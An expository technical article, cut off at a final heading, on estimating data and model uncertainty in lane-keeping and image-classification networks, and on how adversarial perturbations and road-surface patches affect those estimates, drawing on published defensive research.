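# Measuring the uncertainty of a neural perception network under adversarial attack

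## What is measured, and what an attack changes

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into estimates of the surroundings, such as where the lane lines run, which objects are on the road, and how far away they are. Driver-assistance systems use these estimates to steer and brake. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can deliberately make the estimates wrong by changing the image, or the scene in front of the camera, in ways a person would hardly notice. One response is to have the network also output a number for how uncertain each estimate is, in the hope that this number rises when an attack has made the estimate less accurate. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried this in a system that keeps a car in the middle of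 its lane.

The network is a function that takes an image $x$ and returns an output $f_\omega(x)$, where the weights $\omega$ are numbers set by training. In lane keeping, the network predicts the lateral position of a series of points along each lane line. For example, $f_\omega(x) = 1.80$ might mean that the left line is 1.80 metres to the left of the car at a certain distance ahead. Predicting a continuous quantity like this is called regression. Jiao and colleagues estimate uncertainty for 192 such points in every frame.

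A network that classifies road signs returns a probability $p(y \mid x, \omega)$ for each possible sign $y$, and the sign with the highest probability becomes the label. That probability often also serves as the network's confidence score for the label.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the network gives a wrong output. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that no precise definition exists. The most common one requires the altered input to lie close to a real one and the network to misclassify it with a high score. "Close" usually means a limit on the size of the change. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, the limit reads, as in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023),

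$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The most common choice is $p = \infty$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Even a very small $\epsilon$ can be enough to change a network's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed an image classifier's label for a photograph with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

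They explain this with a single unit in the network that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the shift grows with the number of pixels, and images have many.

To find the direction for a whole network, attackers use the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step:

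$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\omega, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one moves the image back inside the permitted limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat both methods as attempts to find the permitted $\delta$ with the highest loss, and PGD as the stronger attempt. In their basic form, both methods require the attacker to know the network's weights.

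An attacker on the road usually cannot edit the camera's pixels. Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot break into the software or touch the victim's car, but can study another car of the same model and change what the camera records. The attack they examine is a patch on the road surface with a greyscale pattern that looks like ordinary dirt. Other researchers have used a billboard to disturb a network's steering angle. A limit like $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ describes these attacks badly, since the attacker may change some pixels a lot and others not at all. The attacker is instead limited in where the pattern can go and how ordinary it has to look. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call attacks on a trained network's inputs evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST.

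The damage to the output needs a measure too. The attack-induced error is the distance between the output on the attacked input and the output on the same input without the attack:

$$e = \big|f_\omega(x_{\text{adv}}) - f_\omega(x)\big| .$$

The attack-induced error is the difference between the network's outputs with and without the attack. It differs from the error against the truth because the network also makes mistakes on clean images. If the line lies at 1.85 metres, and the network outputs 1.80 without the patch and 1.10 with it, the attack-induced error is 0.70 metres and the error against the truth is 0.75. For a class label, the simplest measure is whether the attack changed the label. A finer measure compares the class probabilities with and without the attack.

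Researchers can compute $e$ in a simulator, or by adding a patch to recorded footage, because they have the frame both with and without the attack. A car on the road has only the attacked frame, so it has to estimate uncertainty from that frame and possibly the few before it.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in the correct answer for a given input that remains however much training data there is. On a wet road under a low sun, for example, glare can hide the lane paint, so that the line could lie anywhere in a band of perhaps twenty centimetres. More photographs of glare would help the network estimate how wide that band usually is, but they would not show where the line is in this frame. Smith and Gal use the purer case of a coin flip, where fifty-fifty remains the best possible prediction.

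Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which network weights are right, and more training data would reduce it. For example, most recorded driving is straight, so many sets of weights fit the recordings about equally well but place the line differently in a hairpin. Footage of more hairpins would rule some of those sets out.

The uncertainty on real frames tends to combine data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict steering angles and found very low uncertainty on well-lit frames of straight driving. Those frames had little image noise, which should keep data uncertainty low, and were the most frequent in the training data, which should do the same for model uncertainty.

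### Three uses of an uncertainty number

Whether an uncertainty estimate works under attack depends on how it is used. The designer of a driving system may want it to signal that an attack is under way, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. To correct the steering, the designer also needs the size of the error the attack caused. A planner that has to keep the car inside its lane can use an interval that contains the true position of the lane line, even if no one knows whether there was an attack.

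A score can easily meet one of these demands but not another. The table gives three invented scores for one lane point when the clean output is exactly right.

| Frame | Attack-induced error | Score P | Score Q | Score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 m | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak patch | 0.20 m | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Strong patch | 0.80 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Score P is good for detecting attacks, since any threshold between 0.05 and 0.50 separates the attacked frames from the clean one. But P is the same for both patches, even though only the strong one is likely to take the car out of its lane. Score Q is a tenth of the error, so a designer who knew the factor could recover the error exactly. If each score is used as the half-width in metres of an interval around the output, Q's interval misses the true value under both patches, and P's misses it under the strong one. R's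 interval contains the true value every time, but R is useless for detecting attacks or estimating the error.

An alarm and an interval differ partly in whether the scale of the uncertainty scores matters. An alarm depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing if the threshold is multiplied by ten too. Scale matters for an interval because its width has to be correct in metres.

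P. Jiao and colleagues found that the confidence score in the lane-centring system responds sensitively to the patch but does not measure the extent of the attack, so they turned to an estimated variance. They take the predicted position $\mu$ plus or minus one standard deviation, $[\mu - \sigma_{\text{total}},\ \mu + \sigma_{\text{total}}]$, as the range where the true lane point may lie. If the errors follow a normal distribution and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is correct, this range contains the true point about 68% of the time, so roughly one point in three falls outside it even without an attack. A fixed threshold on $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ would be awkward to use as an alarm because $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is large for distant points even in harmless driving. A threshold that suits the road just ahead would go off constantly for the road further on.

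A confidence score can also fail to reveal an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ against a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The confidence score drops in the lane-centring case, probably because the two attacks have different targets. The road patch is meant to move the car, and it lowers the score as a side effect. FGSM against a classifier directly changes the probabilities from which the confidence is calculated.

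False alarms are the opposite problem. Predictive entropy, a common measure of uncertainty in classification, is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Smith and Gal note that it will be high for a digit that could be either a 1 or a 7, where the ambiguity comes from bad handwriting, not an attack.

### Which part should an attack raise?

Researchers who split uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty disagree about which of the two an attack affects. Loquercio and colleagues assume that the camera adds random noise of a known variance to the real image, and they define data uncertainty as the variance this noise causes in the output. In a workshop version of the work, they count adversarial attacks as a source of data uncertainty alongside sensor noise, and in one experiment they set the assumed input noise to 0.1 to match an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$.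 In the journal version, they attribute data uncertainty to noise, usually from imperfect sensors, but add that heavy noise should also raise model uncertainty, particularly if the training data contained no such noise. Their position is therefore less clear than the workshop version suggests.

An attack differs from random noise because the attacker chooses its direction. If all the weights in the earlier unit, which sums $n$ pixel values, have the same magnitude $m$, random noise of $\pm\epsilon$ on each pixel mostly cancels out, and the sum varies with a standard deviation of only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attack shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much, or 100 times for a small image of 10,000 pixels. Real networks are not single linear units, so this factor is only a guide, but it gives a reason to expect that testing with noise of the same amplitude will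 underestimate what an attack can do. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argue that adding zero-mean noise to the training images is a very inefficient protection, because on average such noise does not push in any particular direction.

The definitions also suggest that errors caused by a perturbation too small to notice come from model uncertainty rather than data uncertainty. Such a perturbation leaves the lane line as visible as before, so the spread in the correct answer should not grow. The right kind of extra training data also reduces these errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of digit classifier on attacked images, its error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. An error that more data can reduce looks like a matter of model uncertainty. A patch that physically covers the paint, however, removes information from the scene, so data uncertainty should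 rise too.

Smith and Gal expect an attack to raise model uncertainty. They hypothesize that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, and that attacked images lie outside it. Training data constrains the network's predictions only inside this region, so different plausible weights should give different answers for an attacked image, and their disagreement should mark it as suspect. Ambiguous but harmless images would stay inside the region and would not be flagged.

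This fits the definitions better, but it depends on the hypothesis that attacked images lie far from ordinary images, and a patch that imitates ordinary dirt may not. Smith and Gal also identify a problem with their own measure of model uncertainty, mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models. Mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, so when an attack lowers that entropy by making the network very confident in a wrong label, measured model uncertainty must be low too.

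Jiao and colleagues do not choose. They attribute data uncertainty to input noise, disturbances and the randomness of real data, and model uncertainty to gaps in the training data and inputs from outside its distribution. A dirty patch fits either description. They estimate both variances and add them:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 .$$

The total uncertainty is useful in practice because it can change whether an attack affects the data variance or the model variance, but the formula doesn't guarantee that either will change. The network calculates the data variance from the attacked image, so the attack could raise or lower it. When one variance is much larger than the other, a change in the smaller one may also barely affect the total. Suppose the data variance at a distant point is 0.25 m² and an attack triples the model variance from 0.01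 to 0.03 m². The total standard deviation then rises from 0.51 to 0.53 metres.

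## Estimating data uncertainty

The usual way to estimate data uncertainty is to give the network a second output. For each lane point, the last layer returns the predicted position $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which predicts how far off that position is likely to be in this image. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to 1994 and calls it the de facto standard. The second output adds almost nothing to the running time, because one pass through the network produces both numbers.

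The training data contain the true position of the line in each image, but no true variance. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) explains that the network does not need one. With the right loss function, it learns the variance from its own errors in position.

### The Gaussian loss

Suppose the true position $y$ follows a normal distribution around $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded positions most probable, which is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of the normal density. Without its constant term, this is

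$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} .$$

The second term is the squared error divided by the variance, so a large variance reduces the penalty for an error. The first term grows with the variance, so it penalizes a large variance on every image.

To find the best variance for a given input, hold $\mu$ fixed, write $v$ for $\sigma^2(x)$, and average the loss over all the true positions that can occur with that input. The derivative is

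$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2v} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2]}{2v^2} = \frac{v - \mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2]}{2v^2} .$$

The loss falls as $v$ increases toward the expected squared error and rises once $v$ exceeds it, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the expected squared error at that input.

For example, if the network cannot tell apart four training frames with the same glare, and the line lies at 1.66, 1.78, 1.82 and 1.94 metres, its best single prediction is the mean, 1.80 metres. The squared errors are 0.0196, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0196 m². Their average is 0.01 m², so the best $\sigma$ is 0.10 metres and the average loss is −1.80. Halving $\sigma$ raises the loss to −1.00, while doubling it raises the loss only to −1.48. Underestimating the error by a given factor raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same factor.

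The expected squared error is not quite the same thing as data uncertainty, because it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\mu)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - \mu\big)^2 .$$

Only the first part comes from spread in the correct answer. If training had left the network predicting 1.70 for the four frames, the best variance would be 0.02 m², and half of it would come from a mistake that better training could remove. The learned variance can also be too small, because the network has fitted the training images and may be more accurate on them than on new ones. Seitzer and colleagues note that overconfident variances are a known problem with this loss.

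Kendall and Gal have the network output $s = \log \sigma^2$ and use the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$. The variance $e^{s}$ is then always positive, which avoids division by zero. Jiao and colleagues use the Gaussian loss for their lane points.

### The version for class labels

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Kendall and Gal have the network predict a mean $f_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each logit. They draw random noise $\varepsilon_t$ from a standard normal distribution $T$ times, add it to the logits, and average the resulting probabilities:

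$$\hat{z}_t = f + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{softmax}(\hat z_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p_{c},$$

where $c$ is the correct class. This is cheap, because only the last step has to run $T$ times.

Suppose a network classifies an image as either a stop sign or a speed limit sign, and the logit for the stop sign is 2 higher. Without noise, the probability of a stop sign is 0.88. If one noisy draw raises the difference to 4 and another lowers it to 0, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, and their average is 0.74. The noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.30 if the label is stop sign, and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.35 if the label is speed limit. Minimizing the loss therefore leads the network to predict a large $\sigma$ for images whose labels it often gets wrong, and a small one for other images.

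Kendall and Gal tested both versions. For regression they used a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, so the loss depends on the absolute error rather than its square. On road scenes from CamVid, they measured how well the predicted regions, such as road and cars, overlapped with the true ones. The score rose from 67.1 to 67.4 when they modelled data uncertainty alone, and to 67.5 when they included model uncertainty as well. For depth estimation on Make3D, modelling data uncertainty reduced the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error barely changed, from 3.92 to 3.93. The predicted data uncertainty was large for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, where depth is hard to estimate from one image.

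Kendall and Gal attribute the gains to what they call learned attenuation. An image with a large predicted variance has less influence on training, so wrong labels do less damage.

### When a large variance holds back the mean

The same attenuation can also make the network worse. The derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted position is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2} ,$$

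so a large predicted variance weakens the correction of the mean. Take a bend where the network is off by 0.50 metres and a straight where it is off by 0.05 metres, and suppose that it estimates both errors correctly, with variances of 0.25 and 0.0025 m². The correction is $0.50/0.25 = 2$ for the bend and $0.05/0.0025 = 20$ for the straight. The frame that the network already handles well has ten times as much influence. With an ordinary squared-error loss, it would have a tenth of the influence.

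Seitzer and colleagues show how this can stall training. They trained a network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. With the Gaussian loss, the fit was still poor after ten million updates, while the squared-error loss gave an excellent fit after a hundred thousand. Early in training, the network fits some parts of the curve before others. The predicted variance shrinks where the fit is good and stays large where it is bad, so the badly fitted parts have less and less influence on training. By the end, they had about as much influence as if training had sampled them with a probability of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-3}$.

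Attenuation helps when the error is large because the labels are wrong or the paint is invisible, since the network can learn little from those frames. But if a frame is just difficult, the network should learn more from it. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to predict how a pushed object moves, and found that the examples it had mostly ignored were the most important ones, because they showed the physical interactions. A lane-keeping network could ignore hairpins in the same way, and its variance output would then include this lack of learning in the data uncertainty.

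Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each example by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \big\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta}(x) \big\rfloor \left( \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} \right).$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when differentiating. The correction to the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the Gaussian loss, and setting $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as a squared-error loss would. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bend and the straight in the example both get a correction of 1. The best variance is still the expected squared error, because the factor scales the derivative with respect to $v$ without moving the point where it is zero.

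Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ as a starting point. In a simulated robot task, it reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and improved the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted mean and variance together fit new data. In estimating depth on the NYUv2 data set of indoor scenes, however, it reduced the error only slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, and lowered the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50, a loss that would outweigh the gain for a system that relies on the variance.

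Another remedy, faithful training (2023), trains the mean on squared errors alone and stops the variance part of the loss from changing the layers the two outputs share. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) singles it out for preserving the accuracy of the mean without extra tuning. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) instead has the network predict $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, from which the mean and variance follow. β-NLL remains a standard point of comparison, for example on atmospheric data in *CAAL* (2026).

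### Passing an assumed input noise through the layers

A network that is already in use may have no variance output, and retraining it is expensive. Loquercio and colleagues estimate the data variance without retraining by calculating how the camera's noise affects the output. They use assumed density filtering, which Gast and Roth (2018) had adapted to deep networks in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*.

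The designer supplies a variance $v^{(0)}$ for the noise on each pixel. Every unit in the network then passes on a mean and a variance instead of a single number. In a layer that computes weighted sums with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the rules are

$$\mu'_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\mu_i + b_j, \qquad v'_j = \sum_i W_{ji}^2\, v_i .$$

Most networks also contain units that replace negative values with zero. For an input with mean $\mu$ and variance $v = \sigma^2$, the output of such a unit has

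$$\mu' = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma), \qquad v' = (\mu^2 + v)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu'^2 ,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An input with mean 0 and variance 1, for instance, comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. At each layer, the method treats the result as normal again and the units as independent of each other. Neither is exactly true, since neighbouring units share many of the same pixels. The variance at the last layer is the data uncertainty.

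Loquercio and colleagues combined this with dropout sampling for model uncertainty and tested it on predicting steering angles and how objects in a video will move. Lower is better in every column of the table. The negative log-likelihood measures the quality of the predicted value and the variance together.

| Method | Retraining | Steering error | Steering neg. log-likelihood | Motion error | Motion neg. log-likelihood |
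|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling only | yes | 0.09 | −0.72 | 5.99 | 6.96 |
| Noise propagation only | yes | 0.10 | −0.89 | 6.12 | 5.74 |
| Variance output with dropout sampling | yes | 0.11 | −1.1 | 6.79 | 5.28 |
| Noise propagation with dropout sampling | no | 0.09 | −1.0 | 5.91 | 4.07 |

The variance output had the best likelihood for steering but the least accurate angles. This pattern would fit the training fault above, though Loquercio and colleagues attribute it to the changed loss and architecture. Their method came close to that likelihood without retraining and did clearly better at predicting motion. They also used the total uncertainty to control a simulated quadrotor, ignoring a network's corrections to the flight model whenever the uncertainty exceeded five times its usual value. This reduced the tracking error by 8% on a figure-of-eight course and by 2% on a circle.

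Unlike the variance output, the propagated variance measures how strongly the network's output reacts to small random changes in the pixels, which need not match how uncertain the line's position is. A network that gave 1.80 metres for every image would have a propagated variance of zero, however wrong it was. If glare hides the paint and the network relies on a typical lane width instead, the propagated variance may also be small.

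### What noise level to assume

The method needs a value for the input noise, which can come from the camera's data sheet or from measurements. For steering, Loquercio and colleagues assumed a variance of 2 grey levels, which they describe as typical for the type of camera used. To test the effect of a wrong value, they kept the assumed variance at 0.01 (on a different scale) and added random noise of increasing variance to the images. The log-likelihood, where higher is better, fell from 0.95 at a real variance of 0.01 to 0.30 at 0.05 and 0.11 at 0.1. For the alternative that combines a variance output with dropout sampling, it fell from 0.99 to 0.30 and −0.11. Loquercio and colleagues conclude that their method copes better with growing noise. That holds at 0.1, but at 0.05 two of the three alternatives scored slightly higher.

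The propagation rule also assumes that the noise on each pixel is independent, but an attacker chooses the direction of every change. For the summing unit in the previous section, the method would underestimate the attack's effect by the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ found there. A road patch is even further from the assumed noise, because it changes many neighbouring pixels together and by far more than a couple of grey levels.

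The designer could assume a larger noise to allow for attacks. In a workshop paper, Loquercio and colleagues show a few images where this seems to work. With an assumed noise variance of 0.001, the steering prediction withstood an attack with $\epsilon = 0.01$. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ changed the prediction, but the uncertainty also rose. When they raised the assumed noise to 0.1, the prediction withstood this attack too. However, they picked images with the lowest uncertainty, and they call the 0.1 a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.32, about three times the size of the attack.

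Assuming more noise also changes the predictions themselves, because the units that cut off negative values mix the variance into the mean. Loquercio and colleagues report a loss of precision when the noise level is badly chosen. The variance also grows on harmless frames, which widens the interval without making an attack easier to recognize.

A larger test by Gast and Roth gives reason to doubt that propagation protects a network by itself. They attacked image classifiers with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.01$. An ordinary network classified 46.7% of the images correctly, but networks with noise propagation and a conventional softmax output managed about 20%. Accuracy rose to 55.9% when they replaced the softmax output with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how certain the class probabilities are. With the Dirichlet output and no propagation, accuracy was 66.5%, so the protection came from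 the output layer and its training.

### Why the variance output can miss an attack

The variance output does not depend on an assumed noise level, but it can be unreliable under attack. The network computes $\sigma^2$ from the same altered image as $\mu$, usually from the same internal features, and training does not determine whether an attack that moves the predicted lane line raises or lowers $\sigma^2$.

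The loss contains the true position, the predicted position and the predicted variance for each training image, but not the attack-induced error, because ordinary training images have no attacked counterpart. The best $\sigma^2(x)$ therefore equals the expected squared error only for the kind of images the network was trained on. In the glare example, the network learned a $\sigma$ of 0.10 metres around a prediction of 1.80. If a patch moves the prediction to 1.10 and $\sigma$ stays the same, the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.20 metres, and a line at 1.85 is seven and a half standard deviations from the prediction.

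The variance may still rise, because a patch that looks like dirt could resemble training frames with worn or dirty paint, on which the network made larger errors. But the variance would then reflect only the usual error on such frames, perhaps 0.20 metres, and the attacker has designed the patch to cause a much larger error.

Kendall and Gal's experiments involve no attack, but they show that the data variance may respond little to unfamiliar images. They trained a network to estimate depth on Make3D and tested it on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. The average data variance fell slightly, from 0.485 on Make3D to 0.461 on NYUv2, while the model variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They conclude that data uncertainty does not increase for images unlike the training data. Their classification results are less clear-cut. When they moved a network from road scenes to indoor scenes, the entropy they use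 to measure data uncertainty rose from 0.111 to 0.264.

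## Estimating model uncertainty

To estimate model uncertainty, a designer has to find other sets of weights that fit the training frames about as well as the trained ones, and compare their predictions for the same image. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the other weights and how much computation they add to each frame.

### The posterior over weights

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution called the posterior describes which weights are plausible after training. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, which usually favours small weights. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then raise the probability of weights that predict the recorded positions well:

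$$p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega)\,p(\omega)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega')\,p(\omega')\,d\omega'} .$$

The model variance for an image $x$ is the variance of the predicted position when the weights follow this distribution.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a real network, because the integral runs over every possible set of weights. Trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean evaluating $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ networks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) adds that averaging the predictions over the posterior has no closed form either, and that the posterior's many peaks make it hard to approximate.

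The practical way out is to draw $T$ sets of weights from the posterior, or from something close to it, and run the network once with each. If $\mu_t$ is the position predicted in run $t$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

Suppose five networks place the line at 1.62, 1.71, 1.80, 1.89 and 1.98 metres in a hairpin. The variance is 0.0162 m², and the standard deviation is 0.13 metres. If they predict 1.79, 1.80, 1.80, 1.80 and 1.81 metres on a straight, the standard deviation is only 0.006 metres.

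### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can draw samples without computing the integral, because it needs the posterior only up to a constant factor. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates how it slides over a landscape where lower ground has higher posterior probability. The particle's final position becomes the next sample, unless an acceptance test rejects it. With enough time, the samples follow the true posterior.

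The problem with this method is how long it takes. Izmailov and colleagues applied it to a fairly small classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run used 512 specialized processors and needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They recommend the method for studying posteriors, not for practical systems.

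Their results also suggest that a better posterior does not always mean better behaviour on altered images. On ordinary test images, the samples together were more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On images with artificial corruptions, they did worse than every alternative tested, and at high intensities even a single ordinary network did better. The corruptions were random rather than adversarial, but like attacks, they produce inputs unlike the training data.

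Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ until the two are as close as possible. In the most common version, each weight has its own normal distribution with a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of values to train. Training minimizes

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

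where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and neither term contains the troublesome integral. To estimate the variance for an image, the designer draws $T$ sets of weights from the trained $q$.

A normal distribution has one peak, so $q$ tends to settle around one good set of weights and leave out other sets that fit equally well. The variance is then too small. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles approximated the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than standard variational inference did.

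### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it switches off randomly chosen units, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally, all units are on again once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. The network processes the same image $T$ times, each time with a different random set of units off, and the variance of the outputs is the estimate of model variance. Jiao and colleagues use this method to estimate the model variance of their lane points.

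Gal and Ghahramani show that this is a form of variational inference. Switching off a unit sets a column of the weight matrix to zero, so random dropout defines a distribution $q$ over weights. Ordinary training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately minimizes the objective above for this $q$. A network already trained with dropout therefore needs no further training.

A short calculation shows why the outputs should spread more on unfamiliar images. For a squared-error loss, the average loss over all the random choices $z$ of units is

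$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(y-\mu_z)^2\big] = (y-\bar\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_z(\mu_z) .$$

The spread is therefore part of the training loss. Training reduces the spread on the training frames and similar ones, but nothing directly reduces it on other frames.

Gal and Ghahramani tried this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the end of the data, the ordinary network predicted an absurd value without indicating any uncertainty. Dropout sampling didn't improve the prediction, but the standard deviation grew. It kept rising in networks whose units cut off negative values, but stayed bounded in those whose units have outputs that level off. The design of the network therefore affects how much uncertainty an unfamiliar image can produce.

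The dropout rate affects it too. Take an output unit that adds up 100 contributions of 0.018 metres each to get 1.80 metres. If dropout switches off each contribution with probability $r$ and scales up the rest to preserve the average, the variance is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2 ,$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th contribution. The standard deviation is 0.06 metres at $r = 0.1$ and 0.18 metres at $r = 0.5$. For given weights, the number of training frames plays no role, although model uncertainty should shrink as the data grow. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and that dropout with an untuned rate looks more like an average over several networks.

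Training can partly compensate for the choice of dropout rate because the weights adapt to it. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's networks, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different uncertainties early in training but almost the same ones at the end. However, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists sensitivity to the rate and the architecture among the method's faults, along with a crude approximation that often underestimates model uncertainty.

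### Dropout switched on only at inference

Dropout is just as easy to switch on in a network trained without it. The code and the variance formula are the same, but the result means something different.

A network trained without dropout has learned to predict well only with all its units on. Training did not fit the reduced networks to the data, so there is no reason to think that their weights are plausible under the posterior. It also did not minimize the first term of the objective above for the $q$ that the designer now samples from. The variance measures how strongly the output depends on individual units, which can differ a lot from how uncertain the right weights are.

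For example, a network might compute 1.80 metres as the difference between two large contributions, 5.00 and −3.20. This works with all units on. With dropout at a rate of 0.1, the output has a standard deviation of almost 2 metres, even if the line is clearly visible and the training data contain thousands of similar frames. Training with dropout would have discouraged this solution by adding the variance of 3.9 m² to the loss on each of these frames.

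A designer can choose the dropout rate so that the average variance matches the errors on test frames. This corrects the scale, but it does not ensure that the variance is larger on frames where model uncertainty is higher. Inference-only dropout may still be a useful warning signal, since an attack could make the output depend on fewer units. A designer would have to confirm this by testing on attacked frames, because the Bayesian argument no longer supports it.

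### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order, and the variance of their predictions serves as the model variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks and found these two sources of randomness sufficient. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because each then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

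They train each network with the Gaussian loss, so that it also outputs a variance. In a small test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, this gave better uncertainty estimates than training on squared error and using only the disagreement between the networks.

Each member of an ensemble fits the training data on its own, unlike the reduced networks of inference-only dropout. The members probably end up near different peaks of the posterior, which a single normal distribution would miss. However, the ensemble contains only one point near each peak and leaves out the plausible weights around it. Because the members also share the same data and usually the same architecture, all five may make the same error, and measuring their disagreement would not detect it.

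The ensemble needs five times as much training, memory and computation per frame as a single network. A sub-ensemble reduces this by sharing most of the network and training several copies of only the last part. Because every copy receives the same features from the shared part, that part cannot contribute to their disagreement, even when an attack makes those features misleading.

### How many passes are enough

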